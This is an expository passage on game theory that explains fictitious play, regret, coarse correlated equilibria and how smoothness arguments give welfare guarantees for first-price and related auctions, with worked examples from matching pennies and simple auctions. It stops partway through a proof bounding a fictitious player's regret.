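# Fictitious play in smooth games and auctions: whether regret vanishes, and how average welfare compares with the optimum

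## Fictitious play and the question asked about it

Fictitious play is a rule for playing the same game many times. Before each round, every player counts how often the opponents have taken each of their actions so far, uses those frequencies as a forecast, and chooses the action with the highest payoff under that forecast. The rule began as a way to compute solutions of games. George W. Brown, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, described several procedures for doing this in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), and his better-known paper on fictitious play followed in 1951. The play was called "fictitious" because it took place on paper or in a player's head. Economists later used the rule as a simple model of how people might learn from experience.

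*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) surveys what economists and computer scientists can prove about auctions with self-interested bidders. One of the problems it leaves open is what happens when the bidders follow Brown's rule.

### Games, equilibrium and welfare

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game each round, and after each round they see everyone's actions.

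Matching pennies is about the smallest interesting example. Two players each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses 1 to the mismatcher if they differ.

A best response is an action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do or what the player believes they will do. A matcher who believes the opponent will show heads with probability 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by showing heads and −0.2 by showing tails, so heads is the best response.

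In a Nash equilibrium every player plays a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if each player takes one definite action, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and both keep left. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by turning over their own coin. It does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players draw their actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both players show heads with probability one half, each earns zero on average whatever they do, so neither has a reason to change.

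Social welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs, and the optimum is the largest welfare that any combination of actions can produce. Welfare at an equilibrium can be far below the optimum. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, so the optimum is 2. It is also an equilibrium for both drivers to choose a side by tossing a coin, because each side then gives a driver the same expected payoff, but expected welfare is only 1.

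### The rule, step by step

For two players the procedure runs as follows.

1. Before the first round, each player gives every action of the opponent a starting weight. The weights are zero or more, and at least one of them is positive.
2. The player divides each weight by the total. The results are the player's beliefs, that is, the probabilities the player attaches to the opponent's next action.
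3. The player takes a best response to those beliefs.
4. After seeing what the opponent did, the player adds 1 to the weight of that action and goes back to step 2.

In symbols, if the starting weight of action *a* is *w*(*a*), the starting weights add up to *W*, and the opponent has played *a* in *k*(*a*) of the first *t* − 1 rounds, then before round *t* the player believes that *a* will come next with probability

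(*w*(*a*) + *k*(*a*)) / (*W* + *t* − 1).

Here are six rounds of matching pennies. The matcher starts with a weight of 1.5 on the opponent's heads and 2 on tails, and the mismatcher starts with 2 on heads and 1.5 on tails.

| Round | Matcher's weights (heads, tails) | Mismatcher's weights (heads, tails) | Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Matcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2 | 2, 1.5 | tails | tails | +1 |
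| 2 | 1.5, 3 | 2, 2.5 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 3 | 2.5, 3 | 2, 3.5 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 4 | 3.5, 3 | 2, 4.5 | heads | heads | +1 |
| 5 | 4.5, 3 | 3, 4.5 | heads | heads | +1 |
| 6 | 5.5, 3 | 4, 4.5 | heads | heads | +1 |

In round 7 the mismatcher's weights are 5 on heads and 4.5 on tails, so the mismatcher expects heads and switches to tails. That pair of actions lasts four rounds, the next pair five, the next six, and so on. Neither player ever randomises, but the frequencies of their actions approach the mixed equilibrium. By round 5,050, when the hundredth run ends, the matcher has played heads in 51% of all rounds and the mismatcher in exactly half.

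The runs lengthen because the record grows. After a thousand rounds, one more observation barely moves the average, so a player needs more and more observations before switching actions.

When the frequencies of each player's actions approach the set of Nash equilibria, as they do here, beliefs converge. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) explain in *Learning Mixed Equilibria* that if the frequencies in a two-player game converge, they must converge to an equilibrium. If an action is not a best response to the limiting frequencies, then eventually it is not a best response to the player's beliefs either, so the player stops using it and its frequency tends to zero. But the frequencies need not converge, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which they never do.

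Fudenberg and Kreps point out that a player using fictitious play has the beliefs of a good statistician who thinks the opponent draws every action from one fixed, unknown mixed strategy. That assumption is wrong when the opponent is learning too. The rule is also short-sighted. Fudenberg and Kreps give a game in which the row player always earns 1 more from the second row than from the first, whatever the opponent does. A row player who follows the rule settles on the second row, the opponent answers with the first column, and the row player gets 2 a round. By keeping to the first row instead, the row player could teach an opponent who uses fictitious play to move to the second column, and would then get 3 a round.

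### What the definition leaves open

"Fictitious play" is really a family of procedures, and some theorems hold for one member and fail for another.

Players may start with any beliefs. *Fictitious Play in Networks* (Ewerhart and Valkanova, 2019) also lets them play arbitrarily for a finite number of rounds before they begin to optimise. The start affects beliefs less as the record of play grows, but it may have a lasting effect on the outcome. If play ever reaches a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing alone, it stays there, because each repetition gives the players another reason to repeat it. In a game with several strict equilibria, such as the drivers' game, the starting weights can determine which one the players reach.

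Sometimes two actions are equally good. In their course slides, *Learning in Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham advise, "Break ties somehow." The half-points in the table above avoid ties by keeping the weights on heads and tails from ever being equal. In general, though, the tie-breaking rule can matter a good deal. According to Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, an early convergence proof for games with two actions per player depends on one particular tie-breaking rule. Without such a rule, beliefs can fail to converge even in games that small if the payoffs contain ties.

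With three or more players, a player may either track how often each combination of the others' actions occurred (joint beliefs) or track each opponent separately and multiply the frequencies (independent beliefs). Fudenberg and Kreps imagine two players who always move in step, both taking their first action in two thirds of the rounds and their second in the remaining third. An observer with joint beliefs is sure that they will move in step again, while an observer with independent beliefs puts the chance at (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the observer has an action worth taking only when the chance is at least 2/3, the two methods lead to different decisions. The literature has no settled convention. Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997), in *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes*, use joint beliefs and warn that their theorems do not seem to carry over to independent ones. The choice makes no difference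 when each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, the case Ewerhart and Valkanova study.

Finally, definitions differ in the order of moves. Nearly everyone now has the players move simultaneously, each responding to the record up to the previous round. Brown had them take turns, so the second player's record already included the first player's latest move. Robinson's 1951 paper on the procedure, *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, still describes each player as choosing "in turn". Berger traces how the alternating version dropped out of the literature during the 1960s, apparently because the simultaneous one treats both players alike and is easier to write down. With alternating moves, he proves convergence for a large class of games in a few lines, but he had to leave the same statement for simultaneous moves as a conjecture. Brown also described a version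 in continuous time. Below, "fictitious play" means simultaneous moves in separate rounds unless a passage says otherwise.

### The auction

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder gets the item and pays that bid, and everyone else gets and pays nothing. A bidder who values the item at 10 and wins it at 6 has a payoff of 4. Winning with a bid of 10 would give a payoff of zero, so bidders "shade" their bids, meaning they bid less than their value. How much they should shade depends on what the others are likely to bid.

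A record of past bids can help with this problem. Suppose bids are whole numbers, a tie goes to the rival, and in ten earlier auctions a single rival bid 3 six times and 5 four times. For the bidder with value 10, a bid of 4 would have won six times out of ten and is worth 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 3.6. A bid of 6 would have won every time and is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so a fictitious player bids 6.

With more than one rival, joint and independent beliefs can lead to different bids, because the outcome depends on the highest competing bid. Suppose two rivals take turns, one bidding 5 while the other bids 1. The highest competing bid is then 5 in every round, and a bidder with value 7 and joint beliefs bids 6 and earns 1. With independent beliefs, the same bidder notes that each rival bids 1 half the time and expects both to bid 1 in a quarter of the rounds. The bidder therefore prefers a bid of 2, which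 appears to earn 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 on average but never wins as long as the rivals keep taking turns.

Welfare in an auction includes the seller's revenue, so what the winner pays cancels out and welfare equals the winner's value for the item. Welfare therefore falls below the optimum only when the item doesn't go to the bidder who values it most. Suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and 6. If the first wins at a price of 5, the bidder and the seller each gain 5, and welfare is 10, the optimum. If the second wins at the same price, the bidder gains 1 and the seller gains 5, so welfare is 6.

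### The question

Roughgarden and colleagues end their survey with a dozen research directions. In the tenth, "Beyond no-regret dynamics", they ask whether fictitious play achieves vanishing regret in smooth auctions, and whether its average welfare over time is guaranteed to be close to the maximum.

A player's average regret is how much more the player would have earned per round by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. In the six rounds above, the matcher won 2 in total and would have won 4 by always showing heads, so the matcher's average regret is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. Roughly, an auction is smooth if, whenever welfare is low, some bidders could profit by changing to bids they could have chosen without knowing the competing bids.

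Together, the two ideas imply that welfare cannot stay low for long among bidders whose regret vanishes. For first-price auctions of a single item, the guarantee is at least 63% of the optimum. If regret vanishes in fictitious play, a welfare guarantee therefore follows, but if it doesn't, the welfare question stays open, because the item can still go to the bidder who values it most even when bidders regret their bids. The survey doesn't define "close" numerically, but given the surrounding theory, the natural reading is a fixed share of the optimum, such as 63%.

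Regret may not vanish under fictitious play because its choices are predictable. Some learning rules achieve vanishing regret against any opponents by randomising. But anyone who knows the weights of a matcher using fictitious play can work out the next coin and win every round. Two fictitious players don't try to exploit each other, so the question is whether they can still cause each other the same losses unintentionally.

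Roughgarden and colleagues mention three classes of games in which fictitious play is known to reach equilibrium: zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, as in matching pennies; potential games, where a single function of everyone's actions tracks what any player gains by changing alone; and two-player games in which one player has only two strategies. For the last class, the proof in Berger (2003), *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, covers the continuous-time process and excludes games with degenerate payoffs. A first-price auction is not in general a zero-sum game between its bidders. In the example with values 10 and 6, at a price of 5, the bidders' payoffs add up to 5 if the bidder with the higher value wins and to 1 if the other bidder wins.

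According to the survey, fictitious play in these classes is known to "converge to an equilibrium (and therefore satisfy the vanishing regret condition)". Players in an equilibrium should have no regret, because none of them can gain by switching to another action. But convergence in fictitious play does not by itself guarantee vanishing regret, because it concerns each player's own action frequencies. These record how often a player took each action but not which actions were played together in the same round, and payoffs depend on those combinations. Monderer and colleagues had shown in 1997 that beliefs can converge without a player's average payoff ever catching up with the payoff the player keeps expecting. The inference therefore has to be tested separately in each of the three classes before anyone relies on it for auctions.

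## How smoothness turns vanishing regret into a welfare guarantee

The welfare guarantee for smooth games and auctions depends only on how each player's payoffs compare with what one fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others, not on the players' beliefs.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Let *u*ᵢ(*a*) be player *i*'s payoff when the players take the combination of actions *a*, and let *a*₋ᵢ be that combination without player *i*'s own action. If the players take the combinations *a*¹, *a*², …, *a*ᵀ in the first *T* rounds, player *i*'s average regret against a fixed action *x* is

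(1/*T*) · Σₜ [*u*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵗ₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵗ)].

The player's average regret *r*ᵢ is the largest of these numbers over all fixed actions *x*. Regret vanishes if every player's *r*ᵢ tends to zero or below as *T* grows.

Regret can be negative. Suppose two drivers both keep left in odd rounds and both keep right in even rounds. Each earns 1 in every round, while a driver who always kept to one side would have matched the other in only half the rounds, so each driver's average regret is −1/2.

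The comparison holds the other players' actions fixed and leaves out how they would have responded. The row player in Fudenberg and Kreps's game therefore has no regret, even though teaching the opponent could raise that player's earnings from 2 to 3 a round.

To get from regret to equilibrium, replace the sequence of play by its joint record, meaning the share of the *T* rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. This record is a probability distribution over combinations, and an average over rounds is the same thing as an expected value under that distribution. Player *i*'s average regret against *x* is then

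E[*u*ᵢ(*x*, *a*₋ᵢ)] − E[*u*ᵢ(*a*)].

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution for which this difference is zero or less for every player and every fixed action. So if no player's average regret exceeds 0.01 after *T* rounds, the joint record is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within 0.01. If regret vanishes and there are finitely many actions, the joint record may never converge, but any distribution it keeps coming arbitrarily close to is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium.

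A mediator could draw a combination of actions at random and privately tell each player their part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would rather commit to a fixed action before hearing the advice. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player wants to depart from the advice after hearing it.

*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each pays a cost equal to the number of players on the chosen resource. If they choose four different resources, everyone pays 1, and this is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that a mediator picks the even-numbered or the odd-numbered resources with equal probability, then randomly assigns two players to one of those three resources and one player to each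 of the other two. Each player pays 1 or 2 with equal probability, or 1.5 on average. Committing to any one resource would also cost 1.5 on average, because half the time it is empty and half the time it has an average of one other player on it. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player assigned to resource 0 knows that resource 1 is empty and could move there and pay 1.

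If the four players cycled through all these combinations forever, they would have zero regret but pay 50% more than they need to. Vanishing regret is therefore a weak condition, and it is surprising that it guarantees anything about welfare.

### An algorithm without regret and a sequence without regret

People use "no regret" for two things. A no-regret algorithm is a rule whose average regret vanishes whatever the opponents do. A vanishing-regret sequence is a history of play in which, as it turned out, no fixed action would have done noticeably better for any player.

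If every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the sequence of play has vanishing regret. It can also have vanishing regret when players use an exploitable rule, such as fictitious play, because they may never face an opponent who exploits it.

For fictitious play in auctions, we only need to check whether the sequence of play has vanishing regret. Roughgarden and colleagues define vanishing regret as a property of sequences, and Roughgarden points out that the welfare bound applies whenever joint play has low regret, "whatever the reason".

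### The smoothness inequality for games

Let *W*(*a*) be the welfare of the combination *a*, and let *o* be a combination with the highest possible welfare. Player *i*'s part in the optimum is *o*ᵢ. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every combination *a*,

Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·*W*(*o*) − μ·*W*(*a*).

The left side adds up the payoff each player would get by switching alone from *a* to their part in the optimum. Because a different player switches in each term, the sum does not describe the payoffs from any single combination. The inequality requires this sum to be large whenever welfare at *a* is small. Roughgarden states the condition for every pair of combinations, but notes that one optimal *o* is enough for his results.

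The drivers' game, for example, is (1/2, 1/2)-smooth. Let *o* be the combination in which both keep left, so *W*(*o*) = 2. With λ = μ = 1/2, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1 − *W*(*a*)/2. If the drivers are on different sides of the road, welfare is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. Exactly one of them would get 1 by choosing left, so the left-hand side is also 1. If both keep right, both sides of the inequality are 0, and if both keep left, the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is 0.

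Now suppose the players of any (λ, μ)-smooth game have played *T* rounds and have average regrets *r*ᵢ. Write *W̄* for their average welfare.

1. By the definition of regret, each player's average payoff is at least what *o*ᵢ would have earned, less the regret:
 (1/*T*) Σₜ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵗ) ≥ (1/*T*) Σₜ *u*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵗ₋ᵢ) − *r*ᵢ.
2. Add this up over the players. The left-hand side becomes average welfare:
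 *W̄* ≥ (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵗ₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ.
3. Apply the smoothness inequality to each round:
 *W̄* ≥ λ·*W*(*o*) − μ·*W̄* − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ.
4. Move μ·*W̄* to the left and divide by 1 + μ:
 *W̄* ≥ [λ/(1 + μ)]·*W*(*o*) − [1/(1 + μ)]·Σᵢ *r*ᵢ.

If regret vanishes, the last term does too, and average welfare is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum, up to an error that tends to zero. In the lecture notes *Optimistic Online Learning and Social Welfare of No-Regret Dynamics*, Barakat (2025) states the bound in this form, including the regret term, and credits it to a 2015 paper by Syrgkanis and three co-authors.

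Roughgarden calls the result an extension theorem. Researchers had long proved bounds for pure Nash equilibria on the "price of anarchy", the gap between the worst equilibrium and the optimum. Many of their proofs used the equilibrium condition only once, to show that no player gains by switching to *o*ᵢ. Roughgarden observed that any such proof also works, with the same constant, for coarse correlated equilibria and vanishing-regret sequences.

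When regret does not vanish, the regret term can cancel the whole guarantee. Without regret, the guarantee in the drivers' game is (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3 of the optimum of 2, or 2/3. Suppose the drivers switch sides every round but are always on opposite sides. Each earns nothing and would have earned 1/2 a round by staying on one side, so their total regret is 1 per round. The bound becomes 2/3 − (2/3)·1 = 0, which equals the welfare they get.

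The derivation also requires less than vanishing regret. Step 1 compares each player's payoff only with that of a single action, *o*ᵢ, so regret against other actions is irrelevant. Only the sum of the players' regrets enters the bound, so one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret. The bound holds after any number of rounds, so if regret falls slowly, the guarantee takes equally long to apply.

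Smoothness still guarantees some welfare when players always fall short of their best fixed action by a fixed proportion. If each player earns at least 1 − ε times what that action would have earned, Roughgarden shows that welfare is at least (1 − ε)λ/(1 + μ(1 − ε)) of the optimum. With λ = μ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee falls from 50% to about 47%.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the game. Games in which firms choose locations to serve a market are (1, 1)-smooth under fairly general conditions, which guarantees half the optimal welfare. An analogous inequality applies to games with costs, and in congestion games like the one with six resources it keeps the average cost within 5/2 times the minimum. Some games aren't smooth for any finite λ and μ. In many models where players build a network, they suffer an infinite cost if it is disconnected, and one player's switch to *o*ᵢ can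 disconnect it.

### The auction version

In an auction, welfare also includes the seller's revenue. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, adapted smoothness by putting revenue in the place of current welfare. Let OPT be the highest possible welfare and *R*(*b*) the seller's revenue from the bids *b*. In the form that Roughgarden and colleagues use, an auction is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ at least 1, if for all possible values of the bidders there are alternative bids *d*ᵢ such that, whatever the actual bids *b*,

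Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·*R*(*b*).

The alternative bids may be random, in which case *u*ᵢ stands for the expected payoff. They may depend on everyone's values but not on *b*, because regret compares a player's payoff only with fixed bids. This comparison also covers a random bid drawn from a fixed distribution, since its expected payoff is an average over the payoffs of fixed bids and can't exceed the best of them. A bidder who knew the current price could often do very well by bidding just above it, and that deviation is enough to show that pure Nash equilibria are efficient. Regret doesn't cover this deviation, though, because the price moves in repeated play and the bid would have to change with it.

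The proof follows the same steps as before. By the definition of regret and the smoothness inequality, the bidders' average total payoff is at least λ·OPT − μ·*R̄* − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ, where *R̄* is average revenue. If μ = 1, adding *R̄* to both sides gives

*W̄* ≥ λ·OPT − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ.

If μ is larger, the argument also needs the fact that a bidder can always stay out and earn zero, so each bidder's average payoff is at least −*r*ᵢ. The same algebra then gives *W̄* ≥ (λ/μ)·OPT − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ. In an auction, then, each unit of total regret can lower the welfare guarantee by a full unit. If the optimum is 10 and the guarantee is 63%, average regrets that add up to 1 lower the guaranteed welfare from 6.3 to 5.3.

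The guarantee is λ/μ for auctions and λ/(1 + μ) for games because auctions have a seller. We can treat the seller as an extra player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the revenue. Adding *R*(*b*) to both sides of the auction inequality then leaves −(μ − 1)·*R*(*b*) on the right. As long as bidders don't lose money overall, revenue is at most welfare, so the auction becomes a (λ, μ − 1)-smooth game. Its guarantee is λ/(1 + (μ − 1)), which equals λ/μ. Syrgkanis and Tardos describe the same correspondence but warn that bidders' payoffs in auctions can be negative.

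### First-price and all-pay auctions

The first-price auction of one item is (1/2, 1)-smooth. To prove this, we set each bidder's alternative bid to half their own value. Each of these bids has a payoff of at least zero because the bidder never pays more than their value.

Let *v* be the highest value, so OPT = *v*, and let *p* be the highest actual bid, which is also the revenue. Suppose the bidder with value *v* bids *v*/2 instead.

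- If the bid wins, the payoff is *v* − *v*/2 = *v*/2, which is at least *v*/2 − *p*.
- If the bid loses, some rival bid at least *v*/2, so *p* is at least *v*/2. The payoff is zero, which is again at least *v*/2 − *p*.

Adding the other bidders' payoffs, which are not negative, gives a total of at least (1/2)·OPT − *R*(*b*), as the definition requires.

The argument compares what a bidder who values the item at 10 earns with what that bidder would have earned by bidding 5. In any round, either the price was at least 5, so the seller got at least half the optimum, or a bid of 5 would have won and earned the bidder 5. If the price is usually below 5, a bidder without regret must already be earning about 5. Welfare could be low only if both the price and this bidder's payoff were low, and the bidder would then regret not bidding 5.

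The guarantee improves if the bidder with value *v* draws a random bid *x* between 0 and (1 − 1/*e*)·*v*, where *e* ≈ 2.718, with probability density 1/(*v* − *x*), which integrates to 1 over that range. A bid of *x* earns *v* − *x* if it wins, so winning bids contribute (*v* − *x*)·1/(*v* − *x*) = 1 to the expected payoff per unit of bid range. If the highest rival bid is *q*, the expected payoff is therefore the length of the interval from *q* to (1 − 1/*e*)·*v*, or zero if *q* lies beyond it. Since *q* is at most *p*, the payoff is at least (1 − 1/*e*)·*v* − *p*. The auction is thus (1 − 1/*e*, 1)-smooth, and the guarantee rises from 50% to about 63%.

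In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid, as when firms spend money on research to win a single contract. This auction has no pure Nash equilibrium, yet the same method works. Let the bidder with the highest value *v* draw a bid evenly from 0 to *v*, and let everyone else bid zero. The random bid costs *v*/2 on average. If the highest rival bid is *q*, with *q* at most *v*, it wins with probability (*v* − *q*)/*v*, which is worth *v* − *q*. The expected payoff is *v*/2 − *q*, and since revenue is at least *q*, the auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth. (If *q* is above *v*, the inequality holds with room to spare.)

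| Auction | (λ, μ) | Guaranteed share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, one item, using the half-value bid | (1/2, 1) | 50% |
| First-price, one item, using the random bid | (1 − 1/*e*, 1) | 63% |
| All-pay, one item | (1/2, 1) | 50% |
| Simple first-price auction of ranked positions | (1/2, 1) | 50% |
| Division of network bandwidth among bidders | (2 − √3, 1) | 27% |

The last two rows are also results of Syrgkanis and Tardos.

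Second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, don't fit the definition of smoothness. Suppose a bidder with value 0.01 always bids 1 and a bidder with value 1 always bids 0. The first bidder wins for free. The second could win only by paying 1, for a payoff of zero, so neither has any regret, and welfare is 1% of the optimum. Syrgkanis and Tardos handle such auctions with a weaker form of smoothness, which gives a guarantee only if bidders never bid above their values.

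### Several auctions at once

Sellers often auction several items at the same time but separately, and an item's value to a bidder may depend on which others the bidder wins. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that if each auction is (λ, μ)-smooth and the bidders' valuations are complement-free, then all the auctions together form a (λ, μ)-smooth auction, however many there are.

A valuation is additive if the value of a bundle is the sum of separate values for its items. Here, a valuation is complement-free if there is a list of additive valuations such that the value of every bundle is the largest value any of them gives it. Much of the literature calls such valuations "fractionally subadditive" or "XOS". For example, suppose a bidder wants only one item and values item A at 8 and item B at 6. The list then has two additive valuations, one that gives 8 to A and 0 to B, and one that gives 0 to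 A and 6 to B. The bundle of both items is worth the larger of 8 and 6, which is 8. All valuations with diminishing returns are complement-free. The standard example of a valuation that is not complement-free is that of a pair of shoes, because the left shoe is worth something only with the right one.

The proof reduces to the additive case. If valuations are additive, the auctions don't interact, so we can add up their smoothness inequalities. Otherwise, the proof fixes an allocation with the highest welfare and replaces each bidder's valuation with the entry on the list that gives the correct value for the bundle that bidder receives in this allocation. The replacement is additive, so the smoothness inequality holds for it. The replacement never overstates the value of any bundle, so the bidders' true payoffs from the alternative bids are at least as high as the inequality requires. It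 also leaves the value of the optimal allocation unchanged, so the term λ·OPT doesn't shrink.

If the optimal allocation gives item B to the bidder in the example, the alternative bid is 3 on B and 0 on A. The bidder's regret therefore has to be measured against fixed lists that contain one bid per item. If this regret vanishes for every bidder, simultaneous first-price auctions have the same 63% guarantee as a single first-price auction.

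The theorem doesn't extend to bidders with complements. Roughgarden and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Hassidim and others that when some bidders need whole bundles, simultaneous first-price auctions can have mixed equilibria whose welfare is an arbitrarily small share of the optimum.

### How tight the guarantee is

With several items, the 63% guarantee cannot be improved, even for Nash equilibria. Suppose two bidders each want one of two items, value each item at 1, and may bid on only one. In one equilibrium, each bidder picks an item by tossing a coin. Half the time they pick the same item and the other goes unsold, so expected welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With *n* bidders and *n* items, the share of optimal welfare falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as *n* grows.

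When a single item is sold, efficiency depends on the kind of equilibrium. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, study first-price auctions in which the bidders know each other's values. Nash equilibria of these auctions are fully efficient, and the paper proves that correlated equilibria are too. Only coarse correlated equilibria can be inefficient. In the paper's example, Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2, and the two bid almost the same amount in each round. Over 100 rounds, the pattern is as follows.

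| Rounds out of 100 | Price (approximately) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Alice |
| 2 | 0.1 | Alice |
| 3 | 0.5 | Bob |
| 11 | 0.8 | Bob |
| 19 | 0.9 | Bob |
| 63 | 1 | Bob |

Bob earns 1.016 a round on average. If he had always bid 1, he would have won every round but earned only 1 a round. Alice earns 0.038, and her best fixed bid, just above 0.9, would have earned 0.037. Neither has any regret, but the bidder with the lower value still wins four rounds. In this case the loss is small, and welfare is 98% of the optimum.

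Feldman and colleagues find the worst case by looking at how prices are distributed. Suppose the highest value is scaled to 1 and the bidder who holds it earns α on average. A fixed bid of *x* would have won whenever the price was below *x*, earning 1 − *x* each time, so if the bidder has no regret, the price is below *x* in at most a share α/(1 − *x*) of rounds. This limit on low prices implies that average revenue is at least 1 − α + α·ln α. Adding the bidder's own α gives average welfare of at least 1 + α·ln α. This bound is smallest at α = 1/*e*, where it equals 1 − 1/*e*, the same 63% that smoothness gives.

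An earlier example by Syrgkanis reaches this figure exactly, so the guarantee can't be improved for coarse correlated equilibria in general. In that example, though, a bidder sometimes bids above their own value. Feldman and colleagues prove that if nobody does this, welfare is at least 81.3559…% of the optimum, and that this bound can't be improved either. In the worst case, the second bidder's value is about 0.726 times the first's, and the bidder with the higher value wins only about 32% of the time.

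The figure is different when bidders don't know each other's values and each value is drawn independently from a known distribution. The standard equilibrium here is Bayes–Nash, in which each bidder's rule for turning values into bids is a best response to the others' rules. The lower bound for this setting rose from 63% to 74.3%, while the worst known example stood at 86.89%. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, showed that the exact figure is 1 − 1/*e*² ≈ 86.47%. This settled the first open problem on Roughgarden and colleagues' list.

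The improvement doesn't carry over to learning, however. Jin and Lu narrowed down the possible equilibria step by step, without using smoothness, until they reached the worst one, in which a single bidder with a high value faces many weak rivals. Their argument uses the equilibrium condition throughout, and play with vanishing regret need not satisfy it. For repeated play with fixed values, the welfare guarantee is still 63% in general and 81% when no one bids above their value.

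### Budgets

Vanishing regret can also fail to guarantee high welfare when welfare is measured differently. When bidders have limited budgets, economists often use "liquid welfare", which counts the value of what each bidder wins only up to that bidder's budget, since the bidder could not pay more than that.

*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a second-price auction. One bidder values the item at 2 but has a budget of, say, 0.01 per round. The other values it at 1 and has a budget of 1 per round. The first always bids 2, the second always bids 0, and the first wins every round for free. The first bidder couldn't do better, and the second couldn't have won with any bid up to its value of 1, so neither has regret. Ordinary welfare is at its maximum, but liquid welfare is 0.01 per round, compared with 1 if the second bidder got the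 item. A smaller budget for the first bidder makes the ratio arbitrarily bad.

Guarantees for liquid welfare therefore need some other assumption. Gaitonde and colleagues assume that every bidder adjusts bids gradually to keep spending near a target rate. Expected liquid welfare is then at least half the optimum, minus an error that becomes negligible per round, even if the bids never settle down. They also report a later result by Fikioris and Tardos for first-price auctions, which assumes only that each bidder does as well as they would by always bidding the best constant fraction of their value. Under that assumption, liquid welfare is within a factor of about 2.4 of the optimum.

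## What bounds the regret of a fictitious player

Under fictitious play, players respond to the record of past play. The rule doesn't use regret, but a player's regret depends on the same record. Monderer and colleagues used this to prove that, for any player with joint beliefs, regret is never negative and total regret is at most the number of times the player has switched actions multiplied by the range of the player's payoffs.

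### Regret as the gap between expected and past payoffs

Let *G*(*x*, *t*) be the total payoff the player would have earned by playing action *x* in each of the first *t* rounds, against the actions the others actually took. Let *M*(*t*) be the largest of these totals over all actions *x*. Suppose for now that there are no starting weights, so the player's first action is arbitrary.

Joint beliefs reproduce the record, so the player expects *x* to earn *G*(*x*, *t*)/*t* in the next round, which is what *x* would have earned on average so far. A best response is any action whose total equals *M*(*t*). Computer scientists call the rule of always choosing such an action "follow the leader", and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes it as the one-player version of fictitious play.

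The player therefore expects a payoff of *M*(*t*)/*t* in the next round. Average regret is *M*(*t*)/*t* minus the average payoff received, so for a fictitious player it is the expected next payoff minus the average payoff so far. In the six rounds of matching pennies, the opponent showed heads five times and tails once. From that record, the matcher expects 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 from showing heads again but has averaged 1/3, so the matcher's average regret is 1/3.

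### Why regret is never negative

Both proofs compare the largest total before a round with the largest total after it. Let *x*ₜ and *p*ₜ be the player's action and payoff in round *t*.

1. Before round *t*, the action *x*ₜ has the largest total, because the player is best-responding: *G*(*x*ₜ, *t* − 1) = *M*(*t* − 1).
2. Round *t* adds *p*ₜ to this total: *G*(*x*ₜ, *t*) = *M*(*t* − 1) + *p*ₜ.
3. The largest total after the round is at least as big: *M*(*t*) ≥ *M*(*t* − 1) + *p*ₜ.
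4. Since *M*(0) = 0, adding up over *T* rounds gives *M*(*T*) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p* in round *T*.

The right-hand side is the player's total payoff so far, so regret is at least zero. Monderer and colleagues call this the Rosy Theorem, because a fictitious player always expects its next payoff to be at least as high as its average past payoff.

The theorem rules out some sequences of play. For example, two drivers who switch sides together every round have an average regret of −1/2, but two fictitious players could never play this way. After both choose left, left improves relative to right in both drivers' records, so both choose left again.

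When all players use fictitious play with joint beliefs, none has negative regret to offset another's, so the sum of regrets in the welfare bound tends to zero only if each player's regret does.

### What a switch can cost

Now follow total regret, which is average regret times the number of rounds. In round *t*, the largest total rises by *M*(*t*) − *M*(*t* − 1) and the player earns *p*ₜ, so total regret rises by

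*M*(*t*) − *M*(*t* − 1) − *p*ₜ = *M*(*t*) − *G*(*x*ₜ, *t*).

This is the amount by which the action just played trails the best action once the round is over. There are two cases.

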